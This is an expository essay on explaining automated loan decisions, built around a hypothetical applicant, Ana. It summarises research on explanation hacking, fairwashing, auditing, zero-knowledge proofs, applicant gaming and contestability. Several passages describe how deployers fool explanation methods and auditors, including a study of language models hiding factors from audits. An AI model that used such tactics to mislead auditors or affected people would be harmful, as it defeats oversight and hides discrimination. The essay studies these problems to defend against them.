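A decision-maker can mislead people with a true explanation. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh name this problem by analogy with p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks significant. They argue that the trend towards advice people can feasibly act on can lead to explanation hacking, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead.

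Ana's original formula gives the lender plenty of choice.

| What the lender wants | True statement it can send Ana |
|---|---|
| To sell her a savings plan | "With savings of 10 you would have got the loan." |
| To keep her from approaching competitors | "Compared with the average applicant, you lost most points through your credit applications." |
| To discourage her from applying again | "With an income of 60 you would have got the loan." |
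| To hide a bonus of 40 points for men | Either of the statements about savings or income |

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe similar motives. A company could tell a rejected job applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have helped, and show an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. It could give easy advice to people it wants as customers and discouraging advice to everyone else. It could also use explanations to hide discrimination, which researchers call *fairwashing*.

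Manipulating an explanation takes little effort. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random numbers until it gets an explanation it likes. For one refused applicant in Australian credit data, switching between programs that search for counterfactuals could bring any feature into the explanation. Some of these programs also let the user list the features that a counterfactual may mention, so a lender can leave out sex and ensure that no explanation reveals a bonus for men.

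The European requirement to describe what the decision-maker "actually applied" rules out inventing a false explanation, but it does not clearly rule out choosing among true ones. American law restricts that choice by requiring lenders to give every principal reason, although a lender can still influence which reasons count as principal by choosing the baseline for comparison.

The third possibility is to build a model whose explanations mislead even when the decision-maker calculates them correctly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and others, showed that a biased model can have LIME and SHAP explanations that look harmless. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), also by Slack and others, showed that a model can appear to offer different groups equally demanding advice when some people could get much easier advice. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and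 others, showed that a company can make an unfair model look fair by choosing how to explain it.

Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this. Ana's case suggests that it depends on what the lender discloses. If the lender sends her one sentence instead of the formula, it can manipulate the explanation almost as freely with an interpretable model as with an opaque one.

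### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the decision-maker to a bouncer who turns a man away from a club because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes and the bouncer did turn him away, so everything he can check is consistent with the lie.

They prove that one person with one explanation can never detect such a lie. For any applicant and any result, half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only lawful features give that result, because every rule that accepts the applicant has an opposite that rejects them. The decision-maker can present one of these rules as its own.

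Even a formula would not protect Ana, because the lender could leave out the secret bonus for men. Her own score would still come to 60, so she would find nothing wrong.

She could discover the lie by talking to David, who has the same record but got the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an *incoherent pair*. They prove that such a pair exists among all possible applicants if and only if the model uses a hidden feature.

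It is hard to find a pair of applications that contradicts a lender's explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data, then replaced certain features in applicants' records with those of other applicants. The result changed in 4.25 per cent of tests when they replaced employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status all at once, but in 0.27 per cent when they replaced only sex and marital status. They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be almost certain of finding a contradiction. A lender might notice so many invented applications and block them.

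An explanation must also be specific enough that another person's result could contradict it. "Your savings were the principal reason" is compatible with any result for David, but "we refuse everyone with your income, savings and applications" would be false if David matched on all three and was accepted.

### Pooling explanations

A consumer organisation could collect thousands of letters and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters it would need. They consider explanations such as LIME's, which are simple rules that should each hold for a region of similar records. The organisation checks how often a rule gives the wrong result for other people in its region, so it needs several people in each region.

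Checking explanations by comparing applicants' letters becomes very difficult when a model has many features. Suppose an explanation covers half of all applicants on each feature, and the features are unrelated. With three features, it covers one applicant in eight. With 20 features, it covers only about one in a million, so even 10,000 letters would probably include nobody to compare. Real features are related, so an explanation covers more people than this, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still conclude that groups of users cannot check such explanations in typical modern applications, which leaves the job to someone with more access to the model. Their result does not apply to SHAP, because SHAP values don't come with a region in which they should hold.

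Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of tests to run on the model. Ana would name a change to her record, and the lender would have to tell her what the model decides with that change. She could ask about savings of 10, or about a man with her record if the model uses sex as a feature. The lender could no longer choose the question, but Ana would still have to trust the lender to run the right model.

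### Evidence of manipulation in practice

The research shows that decision-makers could manipulate explanations, but there is little evidence that they do. Goethals and colleagues describe scenarios, and neither they nor Bordt and colleagues report a lender or employer that deliberately manipulated a post-hoc explanation. The closest thing to field evidence concerns advertising. Athanasios Andreou and others, in a study cited by Le Merrer and Trédan, found that Facebook's explanations of why users see particular advertisements were incomplete and potentially misleading. This does not prove that Facebook intended to mislead anyone.

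The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. If the bouncer problem is real, its victims would not know they had anything to report.

### Fixing the method and recording the model

Scientists can limit p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the data. A lender could likewise register its explanation method, settings and comparison group before it receives any applications. If it had committed to comparing everyone with applicants who narrowly passed, it would have to rank savings first for Ana, even if it preferred a different ranking. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on standard methods and to give the people affected a say in them. Until then, they would require decision-makers to disclose the method and settings they use.

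Registration prevents the lender from choosing separately for each applicant, but the lender can still choose the rule. It could try several comparison groups on last year's applications and register the one that rarely lists an embarrassing feature first. A fixed method also prevents helpful choices, such as mentioning savings instead of income to an applicant who can't earn more.

The lender must also explain the model that made the decision. It can commit to a model by publishing a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of the model's file. The hash changes if anyone alters a weight. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that companies running language models sign every change to their settings and record it in a log that reveals tampering. Independent reviewers would then compare the system with the company's declared policy. In CK's case, such a log could have shown which of her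 two conflicting assessments the company had used.

Secure hardware can show that the log matches what the computer ran. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that shields a program even from the computer's operating system. The chip records which program was loaded and signs a report that others can check. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this to give people a signed record that links their question and the answer to the model and its audit result. They could later show this record to a regulator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware manufacturer.

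These services are not yet widely available for commercial language models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google sells secure machines but does not offer this protection for answers from its Gemini models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service. A lender that runs its own decision trees does not have to wait for them.

### Inspection by a court or regulator

A court or regulator can demand access that Ana cannot get, as in the European procedure for trade secrets. Bordt and colleagues think examiners should use this access to test decisions, because even the source code and training data would not let examiners determine which of several consistent explanations is correct. Such an examination also takes staff and money, though explanations may save some of that effort. In experiments, *XAudit* (2022) found that auditors needed far fewer queries on average when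 they received explanations, but it left open how incorrect explanations affect an audit.

The company may also show the inspector a different model from the one it uses on customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that recognises an auditor's questions and gives manipulated answers. The auditor can defend against this by knowing beforehand roughly what the answers should look like. An inspector of Ana's lender could collect decisions from real customers and check whether the model the lender presents reproduces them.

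Inspectors who check only the features a company reports can also give it an incentive to hide others. For example, if they check only the features named in refusal letters, a lender that never mentions sex will not be questioned about it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem for language models that list the factors behind their answers. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes the incentive to hide them, without adding to the total number of checks. Experiments with five language models supported this, although the models did not reliably infer the incentive unless the researchers explained it. A regulator could apply the same rule by always testing a few features that no letter has mentioned.

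### Cryptographic proofs

*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes each examiner who reviews a bank's model weights as another potential leak. It proposes that banks use *zero-knowledge proofs* to prove facts about fair lending to their supervisors without revealing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that lets someone verify that a statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data.

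Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use such proofs for individual explanations. For Ana, the system would work as follows:

1. Before it receives applications, the lender publishes a commitment that ties it to one set of weights but keeps them secret.
2. Ana submits her record and a random number. The lender combines her number with one it has already committed to, and the result determines which altered copies of her record LIME will use. The lender therefore can't keep drawing new copies until it likes the explanation.
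3. The lender sends her the result, the LIME explanation and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly with the committed weights.
4. Ana's computer checks the proof.

With small neural networks, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking the 13-kilobyte proof took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first finds a nearby record with the opposite result, then explains the model's behaviour there, took almost five minutes per proof. Because the proof applies to the record Ana submitted, it should also prevent the lender from quietly using a mistyped savings figure.

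This overhead seems tolerable for a loan, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the forests Yadav and colleagues tested had five or six trees. A model with 1,650 trees would need at least 275 times as many tree calculations. For models with billions of adjustable numbers, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts the time for a full proof at hundreds of seconds per query. It proposes checking only a random sample of the calculation, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds, but the security of this method depends on statistical properties of neural networks.

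Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a lender from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a proof that a set of boosted trees was trained on a particular dataset by a stated procedure. The proof would expose a secret change to the procedure, but it would not show that the dataset was fair or complete.

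A valid proof can also accompany useless advice. If LIME's settings treat people with two applications as similar to Ana, its output under the formula with the exception wrongly implies that she should save more. The proof would still be valid if the lender had committed to those settings.

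## Whether applicants can use explanations to game the decision

Decision-makers worry about manipulation too, since applicants may misuse an honest explanation. Suppose the lender tells Ana that savings of 10 thousand euros would have got her the loan. She borrows 8 thousand euros from her brother, applies again the next morning and pays him back that evening. If the lender doesn't count her first application against her, she now scores 80 + 50 − 30 = 100 and gets the loan, although she is no better able to repay it than before. This is *gaming*, which means changing what a model measures without changing what it is supposed to predict.

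The case for secrecy has three premises:

1. Explanations reveal the rule.
2. People who know the rule change what it measures and not what matters.
3. The model's predictions then get worse, and the lender makes more bad loans.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that decision-makers often defend secrecy in this way, and that such secrecy is a major concern in credit scoring. They describe a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

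The first premise is truer of some explanations than of others. A letter that lists "credit applications, savings, income" would not tell Ana how much to borrow. A counterfactual would, because she needs to know only one record that passes rather than the whole rule. If the model is complex, however, the same advice may fail for other applicants, even those with records like hers, as Günther and colleagues showed. Hardt and colleagues point out that even when a model is secret, information about it can leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

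### A game between the lender and its applicants

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules for people who respond to them. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first:

1. The lender publishes a rule, knowing what it costs applicants to change their records.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and may change their record from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
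3. The lender applies the rule to x′.

An applicant's payoff is f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, and c(x, x′) is the burden of changing their record from x to x′. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused applicant changes their record only if they can reach a passing one with a burden of less than 2. The lender's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly according to their original records. The lender sets its rule before applicants respond, so it can choose one that takes these changes into account.

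Suppose everyone can cheaply borrow up to 8 thousand euros for a day, raising their score by up to 40 points. Ana's lender could raise its threshold from 100 to 140. Ana would fail again, but anyone whose true score is at least 100 could still pass by borrowing. The lender would accept the same people as before, but the average applicant, who scores 105, would now have to borrow 7 thousand euros to get a loan they already deserved. If an applicant with the same record had no one to borrow from, they would be refused.

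*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that rules that withstand gaming force qualified people to manipulate their records too, and produce unfair results when some people can manipulate theirs more easily than others. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed threshold violates the principle of treating similar people similarly once people can respond to it.

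The best rule can also be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each possible record has a price and an applicant's cost of moving from one record to another is the difference between their prices. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is hard.

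### Gaming and improvement

The lender in this game judges people by their original records, so it treats every change as gaming. Someone who spends four years saving 8 thousand euros counts the same as Ana with her brother's money. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two by asking what happens to the outcome that the lender cares about:

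Improvement = average outcome after people respond to the rule − average outcome before

If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may simply contribute more. Rewarding contributions gets the company better programmers only in the first case, but its past data could look the same in both.

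Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also discover what causes what. Suppose a designer knows that savings and repayment are related, but not which influences the other. People can freely change their savings but nothing else, and the designer must find a rule that improves repayment. If the designer finds one, savings influence repayment. If no such rule exists, repayment influences savings. Past data alone generally can't show which is true, so the designer must have had some causal knowledge. The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause.

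Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, because a lender can acquire causal knowledge through experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* suggests that a decision-maker can also learn which features matter by watching what happens when people change them. If applicants who raise their savings on the lender's advice still default as often as before, the lender has evidence that raising savings does not reduce defaults.

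A lender also can't prevent gaming just by checking whether each feature is a cause. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on an effect can encourage improvement if people find it easier to change the cause along with the effect than to fake the effect alone.

### Advice that anticipates the response

A lender that can't stop applicants from responding to its explanations can choose explanations that encourage the responses it wants. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models a lender that gives each refused applicant one counterfactual. The applicant makes the change it describes if the loan is worth the effort. The lender's expected gain from an accepted applicant is the probability that they repay minus a fixed cost. The lender looks for the set of counterfactuals, up to a maximum number, with the largest total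 expected gain.

Finding the best set of counterfactuals is intractable in general, but a simple method gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that increases the gain most. On real lending and credit card data, this method earned the lender more than giving no explanations or showing each person the easiest route to approval. On the credit card data it also gave no useful advice to people over 60, so Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez added a quota for each age group.

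Their advice may be harder for applicants to follow than the easiest route to approval. They defend this by arguing that people end up in a better financial position. But they assume that anyone who reaches a given record repays as often as people who already had it. On that assumption, Ana, whose savings of 10 are borrowed, is as safe a borrower as Ben, whose savings are his own. The results support explaining decisions when people really improve, but they don't cover gaming.

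König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, drop that assumption. Ordinary recourse methods find the easiest change that would get a person accepted by the model. Their method finds the easiest action that would probably make the person qualified, for example able to repay a loan, so it recommends changing only the causes of the outcome. In one test, a model predicted programming skill from information such as whether a person had a degree and how active they were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals recommended only polishing GitHub profiles, and almost nobody who followed them became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which worked but took more effort.

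One proposal is that lenders should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise and approve applicants who make the change it describes. König and colleagues object that this commits the lender to a wrong decision when the change doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. If the change does make repayment more likely, an accurate model would reward it even without the promise.

Without such a promise, gaming can hurt honest applicants. Suppose so many people borrow for a day that recorded savings hardly predict repayment any more. The lender retrains its model, and the weight of savings falls from 5 to 1 while the threshold stays at 100. Ben then scores 80 + 10 − 30 = 60, and the lender refuses his next application although he saved every euro.

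König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, measured this effect in simulations, one of them based on real college grades. After people followed ordinary counterfactual advice and the model was retrained on the new data, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent, but it did not fall for people who had received improvement-focused advice. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the figure shows how severe the problem can get rather than its usual size. They also constructed a case in which advice to earn a degree fails after retraining, because the people who follow it differ from earlier graduates in ways the model can't detect.

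In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose designing the model and the advice together. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changing features is hard enough that people respond only moderately. In their experiments on credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less reason to game the decision. Both methods require knowing what causes repayment, which lenders seldom know with any precision.

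### Evidence from real scoring systems

The best test of the third premise is a field experiment in Kenya with 1,557 people. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that imitated the apps Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers by their phone use. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a model predicted from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. When participants learned how the model worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average.

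The researchers had also paid people small sums to change single behaviours, to find out how hard each was to fake. Participants could change their outgoing messages and calls more easily than their incoming ones. A model that allowed for these differences lost only about 8 per cent when its rule became known. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

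Random assignment makes this strong evidence that disclosure can damage a model. But the participants won cash they did not have to repay, so they had less to lose by gaming than a loan applicant does. They also had less to gain by improving, because sending more texts could not make anyone richer. Phone use also predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation.

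In the United States, a credit card holder can name an authorised user, whose credit file then shows the account's whole history. From 2007, companies sold these places to strangers who wanted higher credit scores and never received the card. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, simulated adding an old account with a perfect record to 232,467 credit files. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of the riskiest group of borrowers moved into a less risky one. The simulation estimated how much people could gain but did not count how many bought a place. The trade grew without any lender explaining its formula, so secrecy gave little protection. Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, later told Electronic Payments International that it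 had found a way to count authorised users while limiting the effect of gaming.

Welfare programmes offer a clearer before-and-after comparison. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that poverty scores in Colombia suddenly bunched at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. They attribute this to corruption, which keeping the formula from applicants would not have prevented. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found similar bunching caused by households themselves. This shows that applicants do game scores, but not that disclosure led them to do so.

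None of this evidence compares a credit score before and after its factors became public. SCHUFA's points table, public since March 2026, makes such a comparison possible. Several of its criteria, such as how long an applicant has lived at the same address, would be hard to game, though applicants can easily put off applying for a credit card.

### Copying the model and exposing other people's data

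Disclosure could also let a competitor copy the model. A competitor that knew the form of the lender's formula could use the scores of four well-chosen records to work out its three weights and check that it adds no constant. If the lender also stated how much one more unit of each feature changes the score, a single record would be enough. Smitha Milli and others showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that such explanations also make some neural networks much easier to reconstruct than predictions alone do. Ulrich Aïvodji and others showed in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) that counterfactuals help outsiders train close copies, because each one reveals a point near where the decision changes.

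Limiting queries partly protects a model from being copied. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cap the number of different counterfactuals so that nobody can reconstruct the whole policy by posing as a series of applicants. A lender can also restrict explanations to real applicants and their own records. These limits work best for complex models, which take many queries to copy. A few applicants who compared their letters could reconstruct Ana's formula, and the lender can't withhold a letter that the law requires. For a model that simple, the lender has to rely on whatever protection trade secret law gives. Copying can also serve the public, since a consumer group could use a copy to look for discrimination.

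Explanations can also reveal information about other people. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that outsiders can sometimes tell from a feature attribution whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data covered only people who had defaulted, learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that they had defaulted. The researchers also found that explanations that present training records as examples can expose a large part of the data. Query limits slow down anyone who probes the model repeatedly, but they don't help when a single letter uses a real customer's record as its example instead of an invented one.

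### Whether easily faked features deserve protection

Critics of secrecy can reply that a feature people can easily fake is a poor basis for a decision anyway. The evidence on authorised-user accounts partly supports this. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their score without those accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. But the scores of authorised users with few accounts of their own fell by about 5 points on average, although many of these people had probably not paid to be added to someone else's account.

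Other features are easy to fake but very useful for prediction. König and colleagues discuss a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor can suppress a cough with cough drops, but a hospital that ignored coughs would let in more infected people. The case for secrecy is strongest when the people a model is meant to catch don't want to improve, as with spam or fraud. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

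Lenders can often keep the feature but measure it better. In Kenya, people found it harder to manipulate complicated measures, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple averages. Ana's lender could use her average balance over the past year instead of her savings on the day she applies. Holding her brother's 8 thousand euros for one day would raise that average by about 22 euros and her score by 0.1 points, so the lender could safely tell her exactly how it counts her savings.

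## Whether an explanation lets a person contest the decision

An applicant who contests a decision argues that the lender got it wrong, rather than accepting the lender's rule and working around it, as someone gaming the decision does. European law gives people the right to contest many automated decisions but specifies little of what they need in order to do so. Huang and Grote define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. They chose the word "information" because some useful facts don't explain the decision. If the model's prediction about Ana was very uncertain, telling her so would help her challenge the refusal, even though it wouldn't explain it.

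How strong Ana's information must be depends on whether she wants the lender to review the decision or reverse it. The *triggering standard* requires information that shows a serious possibility of error, so that the lender has to look again. The *overturn standard* requires enough information to reverse the decision. A bank statement showing savings of 10 instead of 2 would meet both standards, because Ana's corrected score would be 100. A statement showing savings of 6 would meet only the triggering standard. The lender's record would clearly be wrong, but Ana would still score only 80 + 30 − 30 = 80. Huang and Grote include the triggering standard in their definition.

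They also assume that the decision is fully automated. If an employee makes the final decision, the applicant must also find out how the employee used the score, since a bad score does no harm if the employee ignored it.

### Where decisions go wrong

Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations on several kinds of faulty decision, beginning with discrimination. If Ana's lender secretly adds 40 points for men, the sentence "As a man you would have got the loan" gives her enough grounds to demand a review. The explanation doesn't have to describe the smallest change that would have worked. In one of their examples, the nearest counterfactual for a job applicant called Kenji is that he would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second fact, because there is no neutral way to measure which change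 is smaller. His complaint is about his own treatment, and it can be justified even if the model performs equally well for every ethnic group.

A decision can also be wrong because a sound general pattern does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates Yaojun as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can learn which pattern to dispute from a counterfactual that mentions his diet, but to argue that it does not fit him, he needs his medical history and knowledge of nutrition that many patients lack.

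Ana could be in the same position. People with low savings may default more often, but her savings might be low because she has just spent 8 thousand euros paying off a car loan early. She would know to raise this with the lender if she were told "With savings of 10 you would have got the loan", but not if she were told "With an income of 60 you would have got the loan".

A decision can also rest on a plain error. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. A clerk may have mistyped a figure, the data may be out of date, or the program may use the wrong formula for the ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual exposes the error only if it mentions that ratio, because she can then work out that hers was already low enough. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show her its record and ask whether it is correct.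 This would catch the first two errors. But if the formula is wrong, the income and debts on file may both be right, and she needs to know how the bank is supposed to calculate the ratio.

A lender cannot easily resist a correction of this kind. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out that a lender that trusts its model must accept the model's output for the true record. They add a ground for contesting a decision even when the record has no errors. Models that predict equally well overall can disagree about individuals, and arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers the computer starts from, determine which model the lender gets.

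Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. The 70 are wrong if her record warrants a loan, and the 30 are wrong if it doesn't, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants about such disagreement. This disagreement is a good reason to review a refusal but a weaker reason to reverse one, because the 30 models may be the ones that are wrong.

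The table shows what each kind of explanation would reveal to Ana.

| What went wrong | Contrastive explanation | Counterfactual explanation | Mechanistic explanation | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses her sex | Reveals it if the foil is a man with the same record | Reveals it if it changes only her sex | Reveals it | Nothing more to trigger a review |
| The pattern does not fit her | Names the feature if the foil differs on it | Names the feature if it changes it | Lists all features, but not which pattern fails | Facts about herself that the model ignores |
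| A figure in her record is wrong | May reveal it if the foil differs on that figure | May reveal it if it changes that figure | Reveals it if it includes her figures | Proof of the true figure |
| The program miscalculates | Rarely reveals it | Rarely reveals it | Reveals it if it describes the program that ran | The rule the lender meant to apply |
| Equally good models disagree | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it, because it describes one model | The other models' results |

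The mechanistic explanation does best, though with 1,650 trees Ana would need an expert to read it.

### When an explanation looks wrong

People may also contest a decision because its explanation conflicts with common sense. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas discussed this use of explanations in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict proves little about the decision, even when common sense is right.

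One such intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. An applicant with savings of 9.9 and Ana's other figures scores 99.5 and is refused, while one with savings of 10 gets the loan. If both deserve the same decision, the lender has made a mistake, but the mistake may be approving the second applicant rather than refusing the first. Another intuition is that having more savings should never count against anyone. If LIME gives savings a negative weight and fits the model closely enough, the model's risk estimate must be wrong for somebody with a record similar to Ana's, though not necessarily for Ana herself, and the error may be too small to change any decision.

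Most models get some people wrong, so if an error in a similar case were enough to trigger a review, a lender would have to review almost every refusal.

### Why advice and appeals need different facts

Advice has to be about something Ana can change, but an appeal can rest on her sex, a mistyped figure or a car loan that the model never considered. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that someone with a right to correction needs to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used. BEUC wants explanations under the AI Act to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain to an authority. It also wants companies to provide these explanations without being asked.

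A lender can't meet this need by adding one sentence for each suspect feature. Huang and Grote describe a model for which "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is false. The sentence is also false with "a man" in place of "white", but it is true with "a white man". To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of the suspect features. If each of k features has one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, or 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

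This can happen even with a simple sum of points. Suppose the lender secretly adds 20 points for men and 20 for people born in the country. Ana is a woman born abroad. If she changed only her sex or only her birthplace, she would score 80 and the lender would still refuse her. If she changed both, she would score 100.

The lender could make the search much shorter by reporting scores as well as decisions. The first test would then reveal a bonus by raising Ana's score from 60 to 80, and one test per feature would be enough for any model that adds points for each feature separately. It would not be enough for a model that adds 40 points only for men born in the country, because changing only Ana's sex or only her country of birth would leave her score at 60.

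### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote would let each applicant run a limited number of tests on the model, so that applicants can use what they know about themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, which they call *what-if access*.

The main difficulty is that people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them with a patient who has headaches and can't say which habits might be causing them until a doctor asks the right questions. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, may not have realised that his diagnosis mattered for a personality test. Applicants could test their most plausible suspicion first, or spread their tests over different kinds of feature. Huang and Grote think many would need a caseworker who knows the law, the field and earlier cases.

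The proposal should work well for a wrong record or a single suspicion, because one test would settle the question. But five tests cannot rule out all 31 combinations of five suspect features that a lender might be using. A caseworker with seven such clients could divide the combinations among them. Each answer would hold only for the client whose record was tested, but if one answer showed a problem, the other clients would have a reason to ask the same question.

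Testing also can't show that a pattern doesn't fit Ana, because the formula has no place to enter a car loan she has repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her submit such *overruling evidence* separately. They prove that an ideal model makes no more wrong decisions on average when it uses extra information. But lenders rarely have a model for the evidence an applicant brings, so somebody has to judge it. Applicants will also mostly bring evidence that helps them.

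### Reasons instead of technical explanations

Some lawyers think this whole search inside the model is misdirected. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the law should require a *justification*, meaning reasons that support the decision, in addition to any technical account of how the model reached it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers created explanation methods to understand and improve their own models.
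2. Consumers need knowledge that lets them protect their interests.
3. Weights, formulas and the raw output of explanation methods do not give them that knowledge.
4. A company that sends only such material complies with the law on paper while the consumer learns nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition or bias, but the parties receive legal reasons, and nobody expects a record of the judge's brain activity. A judge who consults an expert can't simply state in the judgment that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a score should have to meet the same standard.

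A justification for Ana would set out the facts, the relevant rules and the argument that connects them. The lender might write that it must check whether borrowers can repay, that people with little savings are more likely to miss payments when they lose income, and that she had 2,000 euros in savings on 1 March. She could dispute the figure, the general claim or its application to her. A SHAP value of −15 would give her much less to dispute. Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of common explanation methods were unsure how to interpret it.

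A justification may have nothing to do with what the model did. Ana's lender could send the same letter even if its secret bonus for men had decided the case. Górski suggests that a language model, supported by logical rules written by experts, could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, but concedes that the results may only seem convincing and may contain false information. The rules might catch a false statement about credit scoring, but they would not catch a true statement that played no part in the decision.

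The comparison with judges partly answers this. An appeal court can examine whether a judge's stated reasons support the ruling, whatever the judge was actually thinking. A lender could likewise agree to reverse a refusal whenever its stated reasons did not justify it, even if the model's output was still a refusal. The stated reasons would then affect the outcome even if they did not describe how the model reached its decision. But the lender could still refuse women for reasons it overlooked in men, and only comparing cases would show that.

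For credit scores, a justification alone would not satisfy European law, because the Court of Justice requires companies to describe the procedure they "actually applied". Górski reaches a milder conclusion than the paper's title suggests and asks for a technical explanation as well as a justification, as do Kolářová and Schmude.

### The Houston teachers

A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, shows what can happen when people get neither. The school district rated teachers partly by *value-added* scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress in tests. A private company, the SAS Institute, calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. According to Courthouse News, the district announced that it aimed to dismiss 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

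SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated the scores or check them, as Education Week (2017) reported. The district therefore couldn't have explained a score. The union argued that teachers facing dismissal have a right to hear the evidence against them in enough detail to show that it is wrong.

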